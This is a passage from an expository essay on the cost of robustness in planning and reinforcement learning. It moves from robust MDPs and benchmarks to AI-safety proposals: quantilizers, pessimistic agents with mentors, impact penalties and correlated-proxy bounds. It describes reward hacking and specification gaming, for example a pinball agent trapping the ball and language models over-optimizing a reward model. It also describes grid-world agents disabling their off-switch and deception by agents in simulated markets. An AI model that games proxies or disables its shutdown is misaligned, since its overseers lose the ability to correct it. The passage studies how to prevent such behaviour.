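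Rectangularity lets errors accumulate. If the landslide risk doubles for one day, the mountain road's value falls by only 1%, from 50.25 to 49.75. If it doubles every day, the truck's chance of lasting 100 days falls from 37% to 13%, and the road's value falls by a third.

Whether this is too pessimistic depends on why the geologists are unsure. If the slope has one fixed risk that they measured badly, the risk really could be 2% every day, and 33.56 is the right worst case. But perhaps the risk doubles only in heavy rain, on at most ten of the days when the truck uses the road. The adversary then does the most damage by using up the ten days at the start, when the truck has the most deliveries ahead of it. The worst case is

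33.56 + 0.9702^10 × (50.25 − 33.56) ≈ 45.9,

where 0.9702 is the discount factor times the 98% chance of surviving a rainy day. This beats the valley road's 40, so the robust agent takes the mountain road and the price is zero. The same holds for any limit up to 31 rainy days. Such a limit is a protection budget spread over time, and the planner can still solve the problem by treating the number of rainy days left as part of the state.

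Rectangularity also ignores links between states. Suppose the truck alternates between two mountain roads below the same unstable slope. The geologists know that the two daily risks add up to 2%, but not how that total is split between the roads. A rectangular set that allows each road a risk of 0 to 2% includes the case where both are at 2%, which the geologists know to be impossible. In that worst case, alternating is worth 33.56, so the truck takes the valley route. In the real worst case, the first road has a risk of 2% and the second has none, and alternating is worth 49.88.

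Planners accept this waste because it keeps the problem solvable. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) cites a proof by Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues that finding the worst case is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even for one fixed policy. No known method can therefore handle every large problem in a reasonable time.

### Letting states share their errors

Goyal and Grand-Clement found a middle course. They assume that a small number of factors drive all the transitions:

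P(s′ | s, a) = Σ u_i(s, a) w_i(s′).

Each factor w_i is a probability distribution over next states, and the fixed weights u_i(s, a) set how much each factor contributes to the transition probabilities for each state and action. The adversary chooses each factor separately, but can't adjust the transitions of one state on its own. If it makes one factor worse, the transition probabilities change in every state that uses that factor, in proportion to the weights. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that a planner can still compute the best robust policy efficiently.

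Goyal and Grand-Clement tried the idea on a small model of drug dosing, with five health states and death. A low, medium or high dose earns a reward of 10, 8 or 6, because stronger treatment is more invasive, and death earns nothing. Transitions between health states are likely to share causes such as a patient's genetics, so treating them as unrelated is unrealistic. They compared a factor-based uncertainty set with a rectangular one, which lets the adversary treat each health state separately. Both sets use a protection budget, but it applies to each factor or state separately, so all of them can still go wrong at once.

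The table scales the nominal policy's score under the nominal model to 100. The error limit is the largest error allowed in any one probability in a factor or a state.

| | Error limit 0.05 | Error limit 0.07 | Error limit 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factor-based set** | | | |
| Robust policy, nominal score | 100.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Nominal policy, worst case | 50.3 | 41.7 | 35.6 |
| Robust policy, worst case | 50.3 | 42.3 | 36.6 |
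| **Rectangular set** | | | |
| Robust policy, nominal score | 91.5 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| Nominal policy, worst case | 45.8 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
| Robust policy, worst case | 52.1 | 44.4 | 38.7 |

The price of robustness is 0 to 7% with the factor-based set and 9 to 10% with the rectangular set. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that factor-based sets are less conservative, and they are right if only the price counts. But at an error limit of 0.07, the factor-based policy gives up 7.1 points under the nominal model to improve its worst case by only about half a point, while the rectangular policy gives up 8.7 points and improves its own worst case by 7.0. The two worst cases come from different sets, so the larger gain doesn't make the rectangular policy better. If the factor model is right, the worst case cuts the nominal policy's score by more than half, but a doctor can do little about it because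 even the best policy scores only 42.3 in that case.

In a second example, about when to repair a machine, the factor-based robust policy was identical to the nominal one. The rectangular policy gave up 2.2 points for a worst-case gain of 1.2 at the highest error limit.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested the dosing policies on 10,000 random models in which each transition probability could be off by up to 0.05. The rectangular policy averaged 74.5 and the factor-based policy 82.1. At this error limit, the factor-based policy has the same nominal and worst-case scores as the nominal policy, so this comparison is in effect between the rectangular policy and an aggressive optimizer, which did better on average even though its model was wrong. Random errors lowered the aggressive optimizer's score by 18%, while the worst case in the rectangular set lowered it by 54%.

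### Weighing the nominal score against the worst case

A robust objective will accept a loss of seven points for a gain of half a point because it gives the nominal score no weight. In 2006 Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed maximizing a weighted sum of the two:

λ × (nominal result) + (1 − λ) × (worst-case result).

The weight on the nominal model, λ, ranges from 0, which gives the robust objective, to 1, which gives the aggressive optimizer. In the dosing example, at an error limit of 0.07, the factor-based policy beats the nominal one only if λ is below about 0.07. The rectangular policy, judged on its own set, beats the nominal one until λ reaches about 0.45.

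When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor's method finds the best policy for every λ in one pass, using a version of the simplex algorithm for linear programs. Decision-makers can then see the whole curve of possible trade-offs before choosing a point on it, so they don't have to guess λ in advance.

Xu and Mannor computed the curve for a machine that costs more to run as it wears out, with uncertainty about the running cost that also grows with wear. The nominal plan costs 16.79 under the nominal model and 29.28 in the worst case. The robust plan costs 18.76 and 25.68, respectively. Full robustness therefore raises the nominal cost by 11.7% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12.3%. Because the curve is convex, partial robustness lowers the worst-case cost by at least as much per unit of added nominal cost as full robustness does. When they simulated each plan 300 times with random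 running costs, the plans closest to the nominal one had the lowest average cost, but plans closer to the robust end did better on measures that penalize large costs heavily.

The method fails when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Xu and Mannor show why with a small example. An agent at a junction can take a sure reward of 5 or a gamble that pays 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. Route A always leads to the junction. Route B leads to a separate reward of 10 under the nominal model, and to the junction only in the worst case. Suppose λ = 0.5, so that both models count equally. An agent that came by route A should gamble, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. An agent that came by route B should take the sure reward, because its choice at the junction affects only the worst-case result, and the gamble would then pay 4 instead of 5.

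So the best action depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. Solving the Bellman equation can't produce such a policy, because the equation uses only the current state. Balancing the nominal result against the worst case may therefore be harder than planning only for the worst case.

### How much data robust learning needs

All these planners start with a nominal model. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn from experience, often in a simulator. Robust learning might need more of that experience, which would be a drawback in addition to the price of robustness.

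Shi and colleagues worked out how many simulator samples a learner needs to get within ε of the best worst-case value. For S states and A actions, ordinary learning needs about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. What robust learning needs depends on how the planner measures the distance between the nominal probabilities and the others in the uncertainty set.

One measure is the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability the adversary can move from some outcomes to others. Doubling the landslide risk from 1% to 2% moves 0.01. With a set of radius σ, the learner needs about

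SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε²)

samples. This is never more than ordinary learning needs. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is ten times less. The saving arises because an adversary that can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at every step makes the distant future matter less. The robust agent has a shorter effective horizon, so it has less to learn.

The other measure is the chi-squared divergence, which squares each relative change in probability and averages the results. For σ near 1, Shi and colleagues prove that the learner needs about SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples. At γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times as many as ordinary learning needs. The learner also needs more samples than ordinary learning when the set is extremely large, with σ above roughly 1/(1 − γ)³. For other sizes, their upper and lower bounds do not match, so the exact number of samples needed is unknown.

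The landslide risk shows why the shape of the set can matter so much. If the nominal risk is p, the total variation adversary can raise it to p + σ, so an error in estimating p causes an equal error in the worst case. The chi-squared adversary can raise it to p + √(σp(1 − p)). At σ = 1, a nominal risk of 1% becomes about 11%, and a nominal risk of 0.25% becomes about 5%. Under the chi-squared adversary, the learner therefore has to estimate the probabilities of rare events very accurately from few observations of them.

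These results rule out any general claim that robust agents need more data. But they concern learning the best robust policy, while ordinary learning seeks the best policy under the nominal model. Learning the robust policy quickly does not recover any reward that policy gives up under the nominal model.

### Measuring robust agents

A walking robot has too many possible states to list, so researchers can't solve the robust Bellman equation exactly and use approximate methods instead. Domain randomization varies the simulator's physics between training episodes. Adversarial training adds a second learner, which pushes the robot or corrupts its sensor readings and earns a reward when the robot does badly.

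*RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark that Chen, Hu and colleagues released in October 2026, contains 17 robust methods and 6 standard ones. Their main comparison tests 20 of these methods in 220 altered conditions across simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and driving. They trained each method with five random seeds, froze the resulting policies and ran 20 episodes per condition. They scaled the scores so that on every task a very poor policy typically gets about 0 and a strong reference policy about 100.

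Chen and colleagues sorted the conditions into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, gravity, body shape or motor strength changes by 10% at the mildest level and by 40% at the most severe. On average, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

These leads measure a gain from robustness but don't directly measure its price, which is the difference in scores when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues ran that test too, but they show the unshifted scores only in charts, without the numbers. A ten-point lead under a 10% change is unlikely to become a large deficit under no change. The measured price could even be negative. In theory the robust policy can't beat the nominal optimum under the nominal model, but a trained policy is rarely optimal, and varied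 training may produce a better one.

Most robust methods extend a standard base algorithm, and part of the lead comes from extending a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with its own base algorithm where they had a match. In the table, online methods learn by acting in the simulator, and offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

| Robust methods | Lead over all standard methods | Lead over own base algorithm |
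|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, altered environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generated futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

In the online setting, a little over half of the lead remains when the methods share a base algorithm. In the last two offline groups, most or all of the lead disappears, and the 95% intervals for the remaining lead include zero. Each comparison with a base algorithm includes only one to three methods.

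Unequal training may explain some of the remaining online lead. Two of the three methods in the first row trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues defend this difference on the grounds that the original research used the same setup, but it makes the effect of robustness hard to separate from that of extra training. The methods in the second row trained for as many steps as their base algorithms, so their 6.6 points are better evidence of the effect of robustness.

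Even that figure depends on the conditions the methods were trained on. For the walking robots, the best-performing version of domain randomization varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10% during training. The mildest tests change each of these by exactly 10%, so they lie at the edge of this method's uncertainty set, and all the other tests lie outside it.

The robust methods did much worse when several things changed at once. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method and the strongest offline one on a hopping robot, changing the friction, mass and motors and adding random pushes, noisy motor commands and delayed actions. They ran a similar test on a robot arm that pushes objects. Both methods scored less than half of what they had without the changes, and the combination was worse than any single change. On the walking task, delay alone cut the score by about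 two-thirds. The hopping robot's commands arrived only 8 to 16 milliseconds late, but a balancing robot falls over when its corrections are late.

Methods also did not reliably work best on the kind of error they were meant to handle. Some errors are easy to overlook when choosing an uncertainty set. Chen and colleagues found that a robot policy that works from camera images kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur.

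### Equal success, unequal restraint

One experiment in the benchmark separates protection against model error from limits on the robot's behavior. A robot arm must open a drawer while keeping the strain on its joints within a set limit. Chen and colleagues trained two policies with domain randomization and added a constraint on joint strain to one of them. They then changed friction, cabinet mass, the arm's control settings and other conditions beyond the ranges used in training.

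Both policies opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes. The policy with the limit stayed within the strain budget in 84% of them, and the policy without it never did.

The two policies look equally good by success rate alone. Domain randomization trained the first policy to open the drawer under unfamiliar conditions, but not to limit the stress on its joints. Restraint did not lower the success rate here, although the drawer may be an easy case, since the arm evidently had a gentler way to open it. The result does not suggest that the same would hold for tasks that can only be finished by exceeding the limit.

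### Learning without a penalty for the unknown

A nominal model is especially hard to trust in offline learning, because the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test actions missing from it. Most offline methods therefore lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, which approximates a robust objective over all the models that fit the data.

Ni, Derman and colleagues dropped this penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026, first appeared in December 2025). Their agent, NEUBAY, trains on 100 models fitted to the same data. Each simulated run uses one of these models, and the agent is trained to do well on average across all of them. It also keeps a memory of the episode so far, which lets it infer what kind of environment it is in and adapt.

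They illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only machine A, which pays out half the time. An agent with a strong enough penalty plays A forever, while a NEUBAY agent tries machine B and then keeps playing whichever is better. Suppose ten tries are enough to tell, and each agent plays 100 times. If B pays out 90% of the time, the NEUBAY agent wins about 90 times and the penalized agent about 50. If B pays out 10% of the time, the NEUBAY agent wins about 46 times, only about four fewer than the penalized agent.

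The robust agent in this example never learns whether its caution was necessary, because its own choices prevent it from collecting the evidence that would let it stop being cautious. It therefore incurs the price of robustness at every step, rather than once as it would in a one-off decision.

On realistic tasks the results are closer. Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 data sets and compared it with more than a dozen conservative methods. On the best-known set of walking tasks it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best conservative method. On a second set it scored 64.7, against 73.3. On tasks where a robot must find its way through a maze, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best conservative method that also learns a model of the world scored 64.9. NEUBAY set new records on 7 of the 33 data sets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant.

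NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the quality and variety of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 data sets with poor recordings and 5 of the 7 with mediocre but varied ones, but on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre recordings of a narrow range of behaviour. Imitating poor behaviour has little value, so there is more to gain from trying something else. Narrow recordings provide the learned models with little information about what happens outside that range.

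Ni and colleagues also put the penalty back into their own agent and varied its strength. This is a cleaner test than comparing different methods, because everything else stays the same.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (D4RL) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
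| Maze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the first set of walking tasks, a light penalty does not lower the score, and the heaviest one lowers it by 28%. On the other tasks, even a light penalty lowers the average. These scores come from the true environment, so they show how caution affects performance in practice, when the agent's models are all somewhat wrong. The comparison favours the agent with no penalty, since Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for that version. Caution also produced some large gains that are not visible in the averages. On one data set for the hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

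NEUBAY also takes a precaution: it ends an imagined run as soon as the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Surprisingly, ending runs sooner made the agent overestimate its rewards. It has to estimate how much reward would have followed the point where a run stops, and these estimates tend to be too high. With a stricter cutoff, the average score on the first set of walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

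The case for trying things out is weaker when a mistake is permanent. A gambler can keep playing after a bad pull on a slot machine, but a landslide would destroy the truck. The agency would learn very little from ten safe trips on the mountain road, since the truck would complete them 90% of the time if the risk per trip were 1% and 82% of the time if it were 2%. It would take about 227 safe trips in a row to get evidence that favours the lower risk by ten to one. Even if the risk is 1%, the truck has only a 10% chance of lasting that long.

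## Cautious objectives proposed for AI agents and what they give up

An agent that can't risk learning by trial and error needs another way to tell what is safe. It may also need protection against flaws in its own instructions. The planners in the earlier sections knew what they wanted and were unsure only about the world, but the designers of a general-purpose AI agent may give it a score that omits much of what they care about. For example, an agent told to make money on the stock market might crash the market because its score doesn't penalize that.

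AI safety researchers have proposed objectives that keep an agent close to something people already trust. A quantilizer optimizes less hard by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of actions a person might take. A pessimistic agent guards against errors in its world model and asks a mentor when it is unsure. An impact penalty limits side effects by penalizing each action based on how much its effects differ from those of doing nothing.

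### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced to a wider audience. It needs a score for each action and a trusted base distribution D, such as how often human dispatchers choose each delivery plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top plans that together account for a fraction q of the dispatchers' choices, and picks one of those at random in proportion to D. With q = 1 it copies the dispatchers, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring plan that a dispatcher would ever choose.

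The plans it keeps have a total probability of q under D, and dividing each probability by q makes them add up to 1. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was: Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost, zero or positive, that the score leaves out. Its expected value under the quantilizer is

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (expected cost under D)/q.

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the dispatchers' at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01, even if nobody knows what the cost is. If one in 100,000 of the dispatchers' plans would cause a disaster, the chance that the quantilizer picks such a plan is at most 1 in 10,000 at q = 0.1 and 1 in 1,000 at q = 0.01. An aggressive optimizer might pick a disastrous plan every time.

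Suppose the dispatchers' plans deliver anywhere from 60 to 100 loads, with every number equally likely, and do hidden harm worth 0.2 loads on average.

| q | Average loads | Highest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 80 | 0.2 | 79.8 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 2 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 20 | 79.8 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer makes 2% fewer deliveries than the best plan. Lowering q to 0.01 recovers most of that loss, but the possible harm grows tenfold and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying the dispatchers.

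Taylor proved that no other strategy scores higher than quantilization with the same limit on hidden harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a more obvious compromise, maximizing a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour, doesn't limit hidden harm. It can settle on a single action, and that action may carry all the hidden harm.

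Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on hidden effects being mostly bad. If they can also be enormously good, the dispatchers' average may look harmless because a few great benefits offset frequent harm. A quantilizer might keep the harmful plans and drop the beneficial ones, so only exact copying is safe. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying or full optimization.

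Long tasks are a bigger problem. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the agent picks from the top tenth on each of ten days, the daily factors of 10 multiply, so some ten-day sequence may become 10 billion times as likely as under D. Quantilizing over whole ten-day plans keeps the factor at 10. But good and bad days partly cancel in the dispatchers' totals, so even the top tenth of plans averages only about 86 loads a day if the days are independent. Over 100 days the average drops to 82, barely better than copying the dispatchers.

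Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score differed from the real aim. An ordinary learning agent, rewarded for moving a car to the right, stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. A hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score forever. The quantilizers did better at the real aim than these optimizers in all three tasks.

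Quantilizers had more trouble beating plain imitation of the human players. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the weaker results. The top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games, while the hopping robot had about 38 recordings to learn from.

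### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that builds its own uncertainty set. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models and updates the probability of each one as evidence comes in. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models. The models can depend on the entire history, so the agent doesn't need the separate states and rectangular sets that the robust Bellman equation requires.

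An agent that maximizes its worst-case value would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. Before acting, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy from its current beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when the agent's best worst-case value is zero.

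The main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as poisoning a reservoir. For the true world-model there is a twin that makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before E can separate the two, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the uncertainty set, and any plan that would bring about E at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. With w as the prior probability of the true model, the chance that the agent never causes E on its own initiative is at least

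1 − (1 − β)/(cw).

This can require extreme pessimism. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.99999. Time spent watching the mentor lowers the threshold needed. If it raises w to 0.9, β = 0.9991 gives the same 99% guarantee.

The proof also applies to good events. The first use of a new medicine has a twin model too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave that step to its mentor. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking for help falls to zero.

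There is no stated limit on how long the pessimist takes to catch up with its mentor, and the full calculation is intractable. Early on, when every plan looks disastrous under some plausible model, the mentor does all the useful work. A rival that acts alone from the first day could be well ahead by the time the pessimist catches up.

Practical versions use cruder worst cases. One common method for offline learning trains several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that this amounts to assuming that every action has its lowest estimated value at once, much as Soyster did with coefficients. They replace that set of possible values with others, mainly ellipsoids, that account for correlations between the errors, and report better robustness. They also warn that more data may not help if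 a cautious operator collected it, for example by always replacing machines before they wear out.

### Impact penalties

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, which charges an agent for changing what it could otherwise achieve. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, the agent learns Q_i(a), the most it could earn on that goal after taking action a. Its reward becomes

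R(a) − λ × [ Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)| / Σ Q_i(nothing) ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and "nothing" is the option of not acting for one step.

Suppose a delivery robot can earn a reward of 1 by crossing a weak footbridge, which will collapse behind it, or 0.9 by going the long way round. If it does nothing, it could earn 10, 10 and 20 on three auxiliary goals. If the bridge collapses, it could earn 10, 4 and 12. These changes add up to 14 out of 40, or 0.35. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.67, the bridge route scores 1 − 0.67 × 0.35 = 0.77. If the long way changes the auxiliary values by only 2 in total, it scores 0.87, so the robot takes it and gives up 10% of its original reward.

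Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five small grid worlds, where the agent had to avoid side effects such as permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its own off-switch. The full version of the method got the best outcome in all five worlds, while a standard agent did so in two. The method's auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough in the crate world.

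The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A version that penalized only losses failed the off-switch test. Penalizing gains can seem wasteful, since the agent is penalized for building a useful road as well as for wrecking one.

A penalty that is too strong stops the agent from doing its task. In the footbridge example, the robot crosses the bridge if λ is below 1/3, takes the long way if λ is between 1/3 and 18, and stays put if λ is above 18. The usable range of λ is much smaller in the grid worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty fraction is 1 and the goal is worth 1 − λ. The agent therefore never goes to the goal if λ is above 1. A simpler version of the agent, which did not plan ahead, left its off-switch alone only when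 λ was above 1, so no single setting made it both safe to switch off and useful elsewhere.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove that a large enough weight on the penalty makes the agent always take the default action, if every other action carries some penalty. They therefore adjust the weight during use, raising it after each step in which the agent did harm and lowering it slightly after each step in which it did not. This steers the long-run rate of harm towards a chosen target. They also replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers.

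The test used a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games in which players can profit from unethical acts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the possible moves, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
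| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful move | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations did not measurably lower the reward. Overman and Bayati say it halved the violation rate, but the drop is closer to 40%. A target of 5% cut the reward by 27%, and always choosing the least harmful move cut it by 35%. Reward varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The method controls only an average rate, and Overman and Bayati caution that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

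### When hard optimization defeats its own purpose

So far, caution has lowered the agent's score on the objective it was given. If that objective is only a proxy for what the designers want, an aggressive optimizer can do worse than a cautious one at the intended task.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it is correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated among human drivers. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does.

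Laidlaw and colleagues found this in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and in a language model trained on a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings. In each case the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than it started. Leo Gao and colleagues had already studied this kind of over-optimization in language models in 2022, using a second reward model in place of human judges. As training continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the second model's score rose and then fell.

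A short calculation shows why a good correlation offers limited protection. Measure the proxy P and the true reward R in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

R = rP + √(1 − r²) E,

where E is everything in the true reward that the proxy misses. E is uncorrelated with P under the base policy, but a new policy may favour exactly those actions where P is high and E is very low. If the new policy raises the average proxy by g, and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the base, the average of E can fall by at most √(χ² − g²). The true reward therefore changes by at least

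rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives this bound by taking the worst case over every reward function with the given correlation.

The bound also applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice, for which χ² = 1/q − 1. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy that is normally distributed under the base policy.

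| Fraction kept, q | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | +0.46 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | +0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | +0.52 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −1.78 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table, but the guarantee peaks early and then turns negative. The last row is a worst case. If E were independent noise, the true reward at q = 0.01 would rise by 0.9 × 2.67 = 2.40, and hard optimization would be the right choice. Designers often can't tell which case applies, because their evidence that the proxy works comes from ordinary behaviour.

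Training methods for language models already include a penalty for moving away from the base policy, usually based on the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This penalty compares the actions each policy takes in a given situation. But a small change in behaviour can lead to entirely new situations, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations encountered and actions taken. Their penalty gave a higher true reward than the standard type in all the environments they tested.

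Liu and colleagues maximize the worst-case bound directly. Their penalty is weighted by √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy, which is about 0.5 at a correlation r of 0.9 and about 10 at 0.1. An agent with a poor proxy therefore stays close to the base policy. Across five environments, their policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The worst case is unbounded in situations that never arise under the base policy, so this agent, like a quantilizer, has to give up any benefit from them.

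All these limits assume a trustworthy base policy, but in practice it is often a learned imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that an imitator that learns by Bayesian updating leaves some probability on strange actions, because it can't be certain that a person would never take them. An optimizer can exploit those actions while adding little KL divergence. The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, so the agent must sometimes stop and wait for a human.

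### Which score decides who survives

Better results on the true goal help a cautious agent compete only if customers, investors or regulators choose agents by those results. In Carey's three tasks, the optimizers scored high on the proxy but did poorly on the true goal, so a buyer who saw only the proxy scores would have had good reason to choose them. In the table above, the same buyer would prefer q = 0.01 to q = 0.25, although only the quantilizer with q = 0.25 is sure to improve on the base policy.

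Competition can therefore put the same pressure on a whole population of agents that training puts on one. If the relief agency pays contractors for each load that leaves the depot, a contractor who keeps sending trucks towards a flooded highway will outbid one who checks the road first. If the agency instead paid for loads that reach the town, the careful contractor would win, as long as the agency counted the deliveries before that contractor ran out of money. Even then, a contractor who can fake delivery receipts may win, much as deception can be profitable in simulated markets of AI agents.

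## Modelling choices that lower the price

A cautious contractor who must stay in business until someone counts the deliveries will last longer if caution sacrifices little performance. Planners can reduce that sacrifice by asking for only a little protection, postponing some decisions until they know more, choosing the best performer among equally safe plans, or starting from the result they need. Caution may even improve performance, because the plan that looks best on paper usually does worse than predicted.

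### A little robustness

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, studied planners who fit a decision to n past observations. In the robust version, an adversary can change how much weight each observation gets, but pays a penalty for doing so. The planner solves

max over x of [ min over Q of ( E_Q[f(x, Y)] + D(Q, P)/δ ) ],

where Y is the uncertain quantity, P weights all past observations equally, Q is the adversary's reweighting, and D measures how far Q is from P. As δ approaches zero, reweighting becomes infinitely expensive and the planner becomes an ordinary optimizer. A larger δ makes the decision more cautious.

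When δ is small, the adversary's best reweighting lowers the expected reward by an amount proportional to the variance. The problem is then almost the same as

max over x of [ mean(x) − cδ × variance(x) ],

where c is a constant that depends on D. The variance term moves the decision away from the ordinary optimum by a distance proportional to δ. At that optimum the mean is at its peak and has a slope of zero, so a small step lowers it only in proportion to δ². The variance is generally not at its minimum there, so the same step lowers it in proportion to δ. Lower variance is worth having because errors in the tails of the model do less damage when the reward is less spread out.

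In one of their examples, a seller pays $2 per unit, charges $30 and gets nothing for unsold units. Demand is exponentially distributed, with a mean of 10 units 70% of the time and 100 units otherwise. A seller who knew this would order about 150 units and expect a profit of $609. A robust seller orders less, and the table gives the effect of smaller orders, calculated from the true demand distribution.

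| Order | Fall in expected profit | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% smaller | 0.004% | 1.3% |
| 10% smaller | 0.4% | 13% |
| 50% smaller | 12% | 65% |

Going from a 1% cut to a 10% cut multiplies the variance reduction by ten and the lost profit by a hundred.

Gotoh and colleagues also built portfolios of ten industry funds from only 50 months of returns. Setting δ = 3 lowered the estimated variance by 42% and the expected utility by 0.07%. That loss is larger than it sounds because their utility function is −exp(−R), where R is the monthly return. Monthly returns are small, so the function's value is always close to −1, and losing 0.07% of it is like losing 0.07 percentage points of return every month, or about 0.8 points a year. Many investors would notice that loss but accept it for 42% less variance.

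Planners often choose an uncertainty set that has a 90%, 95% or 99% chance of containing the true model. In the portfolio example, these levels correspond to δ = 55, 58 and 63, while Gotoh and colleagues consider values between 2 and 5 reasonable. They recommend resampling the past data many times, solving the problem for a range of δ on each sample, and plotting the average reward against its variance. The planner can then stop raising δ when doing so barely reduces the variance further.

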